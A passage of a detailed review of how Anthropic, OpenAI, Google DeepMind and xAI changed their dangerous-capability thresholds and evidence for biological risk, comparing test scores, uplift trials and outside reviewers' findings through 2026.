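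Anthropic's May 2025 policy counted "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way for a model to reach the equivalent threshold. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing a specialist the team lacked could have met that description, but it would fall short of the new threshold. The revision therefore makes it easier to judge a model below the threshold. Anthropic can fairly reply that the new test is more concrete, and that an outside expert would find it easier to apply than a phrase like "substantially uplift".

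### How much doubt a company could tolerate

A company needs a margin for error to be sure a model is below a threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the only two companies that had set a numerical margin, both dropped it. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in computing power. When Anthropic replaced that policy in October 2024, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It said that its techniques could not confidently make the predictions the buffer required, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Google DeepMind removed its own sixfold figure four months later.

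Anthropic's reason is a good one, since a margin offers no protection if nobody can measure it. Still, the change made it easier to judge a model below the threshold, because the company now had to make only an informal forecast. In the same revision, Anthropic extended the time between rounds of testing from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Models can improve more in six months than in three, so the longer gap calls for a larger margin.

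OpenAI's new framework instead gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance to show that a model may have reached High. If a model stays under these scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is not High. The group can also order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation, and the group's conclusion reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI promised to publish its reasoning for major releases but not the indicative thresholds, and did not say what the group should conclude if the evidence remains unclear. The new procedure might seem stricter to people inside OpenAI, but it made no difference to outsiders reading the o3 card.

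The same framework allows one judgement to cover several models. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below the High threshold, versions it fine-tunes or distils from that model ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think they are significantly more capable. This is sensible for small variants, but any error in the original judgement then applies to all of them.

Google DeepMind loosened its rule on retesting in April 2026. Version 3.0 had required a new risk assessment whenever an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google DeepMind also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. Otherwise, the company can keep its earlier conclusion even after a real improvement, and it may run lighter tests to check that the conclusion still holds.

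Version 3.1 also allows Google DeepMind to move an alert threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate" if a model passes it but seems far from the critical level. This could prevent an alert from staying on for model after model, but it could equally turn off a warning that outsiders were relying on. The outcome depends on whether the company announces the change and shows that the model is far from the critical level, but the framework doesn't require it to do either.

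### What a crossing would require

Anthropic made the most contentious revision eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and any insider compromised by a state, and called the revision minor.

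Critics disagreed, pointing out that the standard no longer had to stop theft by an employee with access to the systems that process a model's weights, and that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access. They argued that changing a requirement just before a company must meet it defeats the purpose of writing it down. This is a serious objection to how Anthropic handled its safeguards, but not to any below-threshold verdict, because the revision didn't change the threshold. If anything, weaker requirements make it easier for a company to admit that a model may have crossed the threshold. In April 2026, Google DeepMind instead raised its recommended security for the biological and cyber levels to include measures against insiders.

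A related dispute concerned ASL-4, the next level up, which Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had released Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The policy in force at the time partly supports both sides. Version 2.1 had added a second CBRN threshold, concerning help for state weapons programmes, so Anthropic did have a written threshold to test Claude Opus 4 against. But Anthropic promised only to add details later about the safeguards that a model over that threshold would need.

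All three companies also began to treat competitors' behaviour as a reason to adjust their own safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind may consider whether similar models with few protections are already available, because if they are, its own release would add little risk. It made no comparable commitment to announce when it has done so.

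Anthropic made the biggest change when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments a company would not follow. It welcomes the new public risk reports, though these still rely largely on the company's own account, and raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises.

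These clauses affect how much a company would have to do if it found that a model had reached a threshold, but none of them helps it find that a model is below one.

### New marks for old tests

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not say what score would count as dangerous, so readers cannot tell whether their newer, harder cyber tests changed the threshold. Anthropic had published such scores, so its changes are easier to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers most of the biological tests it had run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier.

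| Test | February 2025 | May 2025 | Was it easier to stay below the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four; no longer valid for ruling ASL-3 out | Same mark, test back in use | Easier than with the test retired |
| Virology questions with images | Expert level in every speciality | Average expert score, 22.1% | Harder |
| Uplift trial | Ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable; Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.1 | Same limit; Claude 3.7 Sonnet regraded to 1.53 | Probably easier |
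| Long-form virology tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in; Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.7% | Same marks; Claude 3.7 Sonnet below 63.5% on both of two tasks | Probably easier |
| Questions on biological weapons | 27 of 33 | 27 of 33 | No change |

Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic had retired LAB-Bench in February and then cited it as below the threshold for Claude 4. Anthropic did bring the test back in May, listing it among the ASL-3 tests with the same threshold and no mention of the earlier decision, although in the same document it retired the virology questions because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts. But Anthropic gave only the LAB-Bench threshold and the new models' scores, and left readers to conclude that the models were below it.

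Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on laboratory protocols, DNA and protein sequences, and cloning, but fell well short on interpreting scientific figures. The mark required human-level performance on all four, so this weakness was enough to keep the model below it. That made it a poor mark, because someone who needs help with a failed experiment can describe the problem in words instead of showing the model a figure.

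Beating the human baseline may also mean less than it seems. FutureHouse, which created LAB-Bench, warned that its human score on the cloning questions may be "unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists", because many of the people tested did not think such laborious questions were worth their time. This is a reason to distrust the test whether a model scores above or below the baseline, and so to have left it retired. Ho and Berg found that most public multiple-choice tests of this kind had quickly saturated.

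The changes to the uplift trial are less visible and may matter more. Deloitte had updated its grading rubric, and this lowered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2.1 to 1.53. Anthropic kept the limit at 2.8. If the new rubric lowered every ratio in the same proportion, a model exactly at the limit in May would have scored

2.8 × 2.1 / 1.53 ≈ 3.8

under the rubric of February. Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 would have been about 3.5, well over the limit. The proportion is a rough assumption, since a rubric can affect strong and weak plans differently, and the new one may well have been more accurate. But a limit on a ratio has a fixed meaning only while the method of scoring stays the same.

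Anthropic also restated its other threshold for the trial, an average score of 80% with the model's help, as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If "raw uplift" means the average score, the threshold didn't change. If it means the difference between the two groups' averages, no model could have reached it, because the group without the model averaged 25% and the group with it would have had to average 105%.

On the long-form virology tasks, the change is visible only when Anthropic's two sets of results are compared. In February, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 69.7%, using what it called its most conservative scoring. It later reported that Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with scores of 55% on one task and 63.5% on another. The older model's score had therefore fallen by at least six points, towards the 50% mark that would rule out ASL-3, although the model itself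 had not changed.

These changes had little effect on Anthropic's decisions in May. It gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger safeguards even though its ratio of 2.53 was under the limit, because it considered the result too close. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 with a ratio of 1.70, which would have been about 2.3 on the older scale and still acceptable. Anthropic justified that decision with the uplift trial, expert questioning and the virology tasks, and did not mention LAB-Bench.

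## What did outside reviewers find when they compared the reports?

Most critics reviewed one company's report on one model at a time. Between early 2025 and July 2026, several groups published reviews that instead compared companies' reports or policies, which helps to distinguish one company's mistakes from industry-wide practices.

### What kinds of test the companies used

In June 2025, Ho and Berg sorted the biological tests in the leading companies' latest reports by type. They called a test a benchmark if it consisted of closed questions that a computer could mark. The other tests included uplift trials, questioning by experts, and written answers that people had to grade.

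| Report | Biological tests | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The other five developers in the survey had published too little to sort.

The percentages are based on small numbers and depend on how tests are grouped. Ho and Berg treated the four parts of LAB-Bench as a single test. If they had counted each part separately, Anthropic's percentage would have been 54% (7 of 13). The percentages also reflect what a company published, which may differ from what it relied on. For example, Google DeepMind reported mostly benchmarks but based its biological verdict on specialists' open-ended questions.

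Benchmarks still mattered a great deal to outsiders because only their results could be compared across companies and over time. Researchers had usually described the method and published some sample questions, so readers could judge what a score meant. But most of these benchmarks were saturated. Ho and Berg considered two of the three that companies used most to be largely saturated: LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge.

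Ho and Berg also doubted that either benchmark had ever measured the right thing. The ProtocolQA part of LAB-Bench uses public laboratory procedures with errors added, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Many questions in the other benchmark reminded them of a science quiz. Its designers built it to help developers make models "unlearn" dangerous facts, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

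The third benchmark, SecureBio's virology test, was the exception. Anthropic had called it saturated because its models beat the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score they knew of was 43.8% and flawed questions were unlikely to account for the remaining marks. The disagreement is partly about the test's purpose. Models had enough room to improve that the test could still show which was better, but it could no longer be used to rule out expert-level performance.

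Ho and Berg called good scores on such tests highly ambiguous, and by mid-2025 nearly all the scores were good. The benchmarks were therefore no longer evidence that models were safe, but they were not good evidence of danger either.

A reader also needs to know whether a company tested its model with safeguards on, because such tests cannot show that the model lacks a capability. In early 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI compared companies on this point in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but had not defined the term or reported results with safeguards on. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Alibaba had published only basic results with safeguards on for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek had published none for R1.

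### What the reports left out

In August 2025 a group from several research organisations, including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, proposed STREAM, a standard for what a report should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. The group built it partly on a checklist by Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's evidence on o1-preview, and revised their drafts after comments from 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*).

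| Group | Criteria | An example of what a company should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model it tested, and with which safeguards |
| Performance | 3 | How uncertain the score is and how many runs it is based on |
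| Comparison scores | 5 | Who the human experts were and how well they did |
| Interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the conclusion |

A company gets one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. For example, it partly meets the criterion on rule-in and rule-out scores if it says whether the test could provide strong evidence either way. It gets the full point only if it gives the score ranges, justifies them, and says whether it chose them before running the test. The information has to be in the report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count.

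The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

Two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published that spring, before the standard existed. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, then settled their differences with the third author. They sent their findings to each company's safety team and considered any objections. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

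| Report | Best-documented benchmark | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, and questions on hazardous knowledge | 5 of 19 |

These are each company's best results, and they count partly met criteria as met. OpenAI met only 8 of 22 criteria for its long-form questions on biological threats. The three companies were also among the most open in the industry. Reed and colleagues chose them because some others had published no report on their leading model, or too little to score.

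Each company disclosed things that the others left out. For the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out human scores, which the other two gave. If each company had copied the best practices of the other two, it would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria.

Two of the omissions changed what readers would conclude. The first was that Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model beat experts on three of the six question sets and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison unfairly favors the model, because the human experts took a harder version of the test.

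The second concerned o3. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% in virology, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended asking for every correct answer, and in that harder format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Although OpenAI reported its scores before SecureBio published this advice, it could have told readers that the easier format might hide an improvement.

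No company even partly met the remaining seven criteria. None printed a sample question with its answer, fully described its elicitation, or stated which results would have changed its conclusion.

STREAM's first version doesn't cover uplift trials or questioning by experts, both of which Anthropic had relied on for its verdicts. The review's scores therefore reflect the evidence that readers could compare more than the evidence that mattered most to the companies.

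### No rule for getting from scores to a verdict

Zach Stein-Perlman had already criticized all three companies for the last of these omissions in June 2025, after objecting to their reports one by one. He argued that the companies publish test results and then announce that a model is not too dangerous, without explaining how the results support that conclusion. Many of the results looked strong, so readers needed that explanation most. He also argued that the companies failed to get the best performance out of their models and shared too little for outsiders to tell how large the shortfall was.

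He wanted companies to publish their results, explain how they interpreted them, and say what would change their minds. He thought this should be easy, whereas better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort.

The review by Reed and colleagues supports his first charge with a more systematic method, though it also shows that the companies differed. Anthropic published a threshold for many individual tests but did not explain how the thresholds combined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored in the inconclusive range on one test, below the threshold on another and within the limit in the uplift trials, and there was no published rule for reaching a verdict from those mixed results. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" but kept them private.

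Reed and colleagues accept that a company may not want to decide by formula. They recommend that it state in advance what set of results would suggest a higher risk than it expects. The statement would not be binding, but readers could see if the company departed from it and ask why.

The missing step can be traced to the companies' policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies for SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

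Their ideal policy begins with a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. The company then decides what measurable sign would show that a model threatens to exceed that tolerance, and what level of protection must be in place once the sign appears. A test score then has a clear meaning because it corresponds to an amount of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and they tended to use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

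Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance (who decides and who checks), compared with a median of 20%, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, compared with a median of 17%. Companies could therefore improve weak governance by copying competitors, but they had almost no good examples to follow for making vague thresholds clearer.

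Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also reflect only whether a commitment was present in the text, not its quality or whether the company kept it. A company could gain marks by publishing a number it had no way to measure, such as Anthropic's abandoned sixfold safety margin.

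### Overall grades and trials with people

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The index has 37 indicators in six areas. Two of those areas, how a company assesses risk and the quality of its safety policy, bear directly on judgments that a model is below a risk threshold.

| Company | Overall (A is 4.0) | Risk assessment | Safety policy |
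|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The overall grades also reflect matters such as military work, watermarks and whistleblower protection, so they are a poor guide to how well a company tests for biological or cyber risk. The three leading companies got the same grade on risk assessment. The institute again found that thresholds were rarely quantitative, and it advised all three to make theirs measurable.

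Most relevantly, it found no uplift trial for any of the nine leading models it examined. A year earlier, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found such a trial only at Anthropic. Anthropic had run trials with Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with doctorates worked out a difficult virology procedure, but not with its successor, Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since the *GPT-5 System Card*. Google DeepMind reported none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an outside laboratory had included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in a trial with novices.

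The finding is less damning than it sounds, because trials with people take time and companies now release new models every few months. Ho and Berg had suggested running the most demanding trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model. A trial also matters less once a company has added safeguards and stopped claiming that its model is below the threshold. But a company that makes that claim based on a trial of an older model has to show that the new model is not much more helpful to people than the old one.

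The reviewers also found almost no independent checking. Companies had outsiders test their models, but the institute found that developers had paid some of these testers, and that hardly any company had let an independent body review the company's own tests.

The institute bases its grades largely on what companies publish, which it has no means of verifying, so an F for risk assessment may mean that a company ran no tests or that it didn't publish them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights openly, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That responds to criticism of Mistral's safeguards, but it doesn't explain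 why the company published no tests of what its models could do before anyone added controls.

### Which details are too dangerous to publish

Companies have serious reasons to withhold some of the information the reviewers wanted. A list of the steps a model handles well could show an attacker where to use it, and the questions in a good biological test may contain hazardous information. Publishing the questions also lets them leak into the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

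McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard to address this problem. A company may omit a sensitive detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. It can also redact the dangerous parts of sample questions and still show how hard the questions are and what kind of answer they require. OpenAI had published questions in this form in 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had partly met the condition for omitting details, sharing its complete assessment with its testing partners but publishing none of their findings.

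Ho and Berg agreed that secrecy was partly justified, but thought it could not explain everything the reports left out. Knowing whether the scale in Anthropic's uplift trial stopped at 100%, or whether the people who questioned OpenAI's models were experts, would not help anyone build a weapon. Government guidance suggests that much of the useful information is similarly harmless. The list in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* includes a test's purpose and method, the model version and the uncertainty in the results, most of which can be published without revealing any dangerous test questions.

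Elicitation is a harder case, because a full account of how testers got the most out of a model could help both attackers and competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that an outside body could see the details and confirm that the testers followed good practice. This would answer Stein-Perlman's second criticism better than a longer report, since most readers couldn't judge the details. It would work only if that body had the time and independence to disagree with the company.

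A second reply to the critics, which is partly true, is that they are hardest on the companies that publish the most. Anthropic disclosed its thresholds and Stein-Perlman called two of them absurd, while a company that disclosed none could be criticised only for not disclosing them. Ho and Berg could examine ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek-R1. If bad publicity depends on how many faults outsiders can find, a company can avoid it by publishing less.

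The rankings work against this incentive, since both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute put Anthropic first and gave very low marks to companies that disclosed little. A detailed objection is also more useful than a low grade to anyone who wants to improve a test. But neither point makes a weak argument stronger, and a company that deserves credit for disclosing a threshold may still have chosen a bad one.

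### The case that the tests overstate the danger

Most of the reviewers worried that companies were too ready to call a model safe. But some sceptics think the tests overstate the risk, because they measure knowledge while the real obstacles to making a biological weapon are physical.

Ho and Berg's first objection, like OpenAI's early argument about novices, concerns hands-on skill. They distinguish "somatic" tacit knowledge, which people acquire through physical practice, from practical knowledge that someone could in principle put into words. A written test can cover only the second kind. Neither OpenAI's tacit knowledge test nor Anthropic's uplift trials involved laboratory work.

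The second objection, made by virologists, is that such work needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. Existing tests hardly covered this. Ho and Berg quote a related argument from a writer named Norwood, that AI might help most with design, but any design must then be tested repeatedly in the real world, where projects tend to stall.

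Ho and Berg accepted much of this, writing that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they were less sure that the physical obstacles were as large as the sceptics believed. Expert virologists did not seem to rank manual skill far above the other difficulties. High scores on tests of practical knowledge should also shift the opinion of anyone who thinks tacit knowledge in general is the barrier, since some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Many people already have access to laboratories, so the cost of building one would not stop them.

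They concluded that the danger was plausible and nobody could rule it out, so Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Most of the sceptics' arguments are compatible with this conclusion, because judging a model to be below the threshold requires evidence that the danger is absent. The physical obstacles could provide that evidence only if someone measured how much they hinder people who have a capable model advising them.

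That would take trials in real laboratories, and Ho and Berg warned that even these might be inconclusive. A trial could overstate the danger if its task is too simple or the organisers provide equipment an attacker would struggle to get. It could understate the danger because volunteers work for a few weeks on a task they don't much care about, while a real attacker might persist for a year.

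## When and why did developers stop ruling out dangerous capability?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice with a biological weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could do so. Within three months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had taken much the same position on their own best models, and xAI had come close to it. OpenAI didn't take this position on cyberattacks until February 2026.

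### Two Claude models, two verdicts

Anthropic put both models through the same biological tests.

| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: average score (25% with the internet only) | 63% | 42% | – |
| Uplift trial: ratio | 2.53 | 1.70 | 2.8 or less is acceptable |
| Long-form virology, first task | 83% | 55% | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in |
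| Long-form virology, second task | 72% | 63.5% | The same |
| Questions on biological weapons | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Above the experts' average | Above the experts' average | The experts' average (test now saturated) |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | Failed | Failed | Full success for at least one pathogen |
| Questioning by experts | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | The experts' judgment |

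Half of these tests did not distinguish the models. They got the same score on the weapons questions, which Anthropic considered unreliable because people had graded the answers. Both beat the virologists and failed the screening test. The models differed on the uplift trial and the long virology tasks, and in the experts' opinions of them. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

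Opus 4's 83% on the first virology task was the only result in the table to reach a mark that Anthropic still trusted as a sign of ASL-3. In the uplift trial, Opus 4's result was 2.53, within the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had used to clear Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic said it was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

The size of the trial makes this a sensible reading. Each group had 8 to 10 people. If the groups had nine members each and the ± figures Anthropic gave (13 points for Opus 4 and for the internet-only group, 11 for Sonnet 4) are standard deviations, the relative error of Opus 4's ratio is about

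√((4.3/63)² + (4.3/25)²) ≈ 0.19.

That gives a 95% range of roughly 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4, which includes the limit, and about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, which is below it. So the trial could distinguish a model that was probably within the limit from one that might not be. The Sonnet 4 result is less certain than its range suggests, because participants in that group used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable.

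Everyone in the trial, including the people who used Opus 4, still made at least one critical mistake. In February, the same finding had been Anthropic's best evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold, but in May it was not enough to show the same for Opus 4.

Test results were only part of the reason for the change. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before its policy required them, and it expected to need practice. When it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it was still studying whether the model needed it and said it might return to ASL-2 if not. The date Anthropic adopted ASL-3 is therefore weak evidence of when, or whether, its models became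 dangerous.

### The same scores under two rules

A company can treat a model as safe until tests show a dangerous capability, or as possibly dangerous until tests rule one out. The choice of rule determines the company's conclusion only when the test results are ambiguous.

For example, Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks. Under the first rule, the model stays at ASL-2 because neither score is above the 80% that would rule ASL-3 in. Under the second, neither score is below the 50% that would rule ASL-3 out, so the model would need ASL-3 safeguards unless other evidence cleared it.

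Anthropic's policy had contained the second rule since 2024. But in explaining Sonnet 4's virology results, Anthropic wrote that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is how a company would argue under the first rule. The ASL-3 report went further, stating that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with two scores above the rule-out mark.

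Anthropic had a better argument for ASL-2. Its instructions were to evaluate a model further if it scored between 50% and 80%, and it had done so. The uplift trial put Sonnet 4 well within the limit, and Deloitte's experts found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The trial and the experts' findings make a reasonable case for ASL-2, but the virology tasks add nothing to it.

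Under the first rule, a developer will sometimes release a dangerous model without protection, while under the second it will sometimes put safeguards on a harmless one, which uses computing power and blocks some legitimate questions from biologists. When the possible harm is a pandemic, the second mistake is much easier to accept. But under the second rule, a company with poor tests could never clear any model, however harmless. Anthropic avoided this problem at the next level up. It said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, citing a biosecurity expert who found Opus 4 about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at helping specialists design new threats.

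### OpenAI's first High rating

Four weeks after Anthropic's release, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that some successors of o3 would reach that level. He was mainly worried about models helping people with no background in biology to copy threats that experts already knew.

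OpenAI admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. It also said it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Both points support adopting the second rule. OpenAI maintained that o3 was below High, although it had already given o3 an early version of the new safeguards.

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, was the first successor to be rated High. It combined deep research's ability to search and write reports with a browser it could operate and a tool for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) stated that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would, as a precaution, treat it as High. Its earlier models had been on the cusp of High, and OpenAI argued that several recent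 improvements, each of which might look minor by itself, could together move a model over the threshold.

This is a good argument against judging each model only by how much it improves on the last one. Anthropic had the same concern about a set of creative biology questions, on which it feared that gradual gains could hide the crossing of a threshold. But the argument requires the gains to exist, and on OpenAI's standard tests they were small or absent:

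- On SecureBio's virology questions, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models.
- On tacit knowledge, it scored between the 80th percentile of experts (63%) and their consensus (80%), as o3 had.
- On open-ended ProtocolQA, it got the best score of any OpenAI model, but still less than the median expert's 42%.

In April, OpenAI had reported that one version of o3 scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median expert. After OpenAI removed more answers that the model could have found online, o3's score fell below the median too. No model now matched a typical expert on the test that had given OpenAI its best evidence of safety. The evidence that models could not coach a novice therefore looked slightly stronger in July than in April, yet OpenAI no longer ruled out dangerous capability.

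OpenAI's new evidence came from eight SecureBio staff members who had used the model. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better at those that required combining many sources, which they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious user. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the model answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about one time in 20, so the improvement is probably real. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap is a poor estimate of the difference on biology in general.

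Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the model trained not to refuse. They thought it would help graduate students with laboratory experience the most. They said that beginners would still need practical skills and judgment, and that some of the model's errors could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. They thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who kept trying.

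In September 2024, OpenAI had used almost the same point about laboratory skills to explain why it did not rate o1-preview as High. The experts had not refuted the point, but OpenAI no longer treated it as sufficient. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said publicly that he could not be sure whether the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", as Fortune (2025) reported.

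### Google DeepMind and xAI

Two weeks after ChatGPT agent came out, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that works on several ideas in parallel before answering. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it was the company's first model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind said it needed more study to determine whether the model had also reached the Critical Capability Level. In the meantime it added safeguards, and its internal safety council reviewed a safety case for them before launch.

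The model scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every set of multiple-choice questions, and its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed. But Google DeepMind concluded, in almost the same words it had used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model did not consistently or completely get a user past all the key bottlenecks. In the spring, that finding had been a reason to place a model below the alert threshold.

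This time Google DeepMind also asked eight internal and seven external experts to work through scenarios from beginning to end, including everything an attacker with few resources would need. It then surveyed them on how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google DeepMind named this exercise, along with the model's general capabilities, as the main reason for the alert.

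These estimates are more subjective than test scores. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, and Google DeepMind published none of their figures. But they assessed what a person could do with the model's help, which is what the threshold is about and what a multiple-choice test can't measure. Outside testers, however, found that the model sometimes made errors that only an expert would notice, which would be a serious problem for a novice relying on it.

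Google DeepMind was less cautious about cyber in the same document. Deep Think was above the alert for both CBRN and cyber. The company said more evaluation was needed for CBRN, but said without qualification that the model had not reached the critical level for cyber, although it solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in the key skills benchmark. Google DeepMind could defend the difference by pointing out that the model had failed most of the hard cyber challenges, while experts had reported substantial help with parts of a CBRN attack.

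xAI's position on Grok 4, which it published on 20 August, was the least hesitant. The other three companies said they had not established that their models were dangerous. xAI wrote that frontier models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for making biological weapons, and relied on its filters to keep the risk low. It added that a high score showed a greater ability to help develop weapons and did not necessarily mean more risk. Unlike the other companies, xAI did not present this as a change from an earlier verdict, since it had never published one.

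### When safety depends on safeguards

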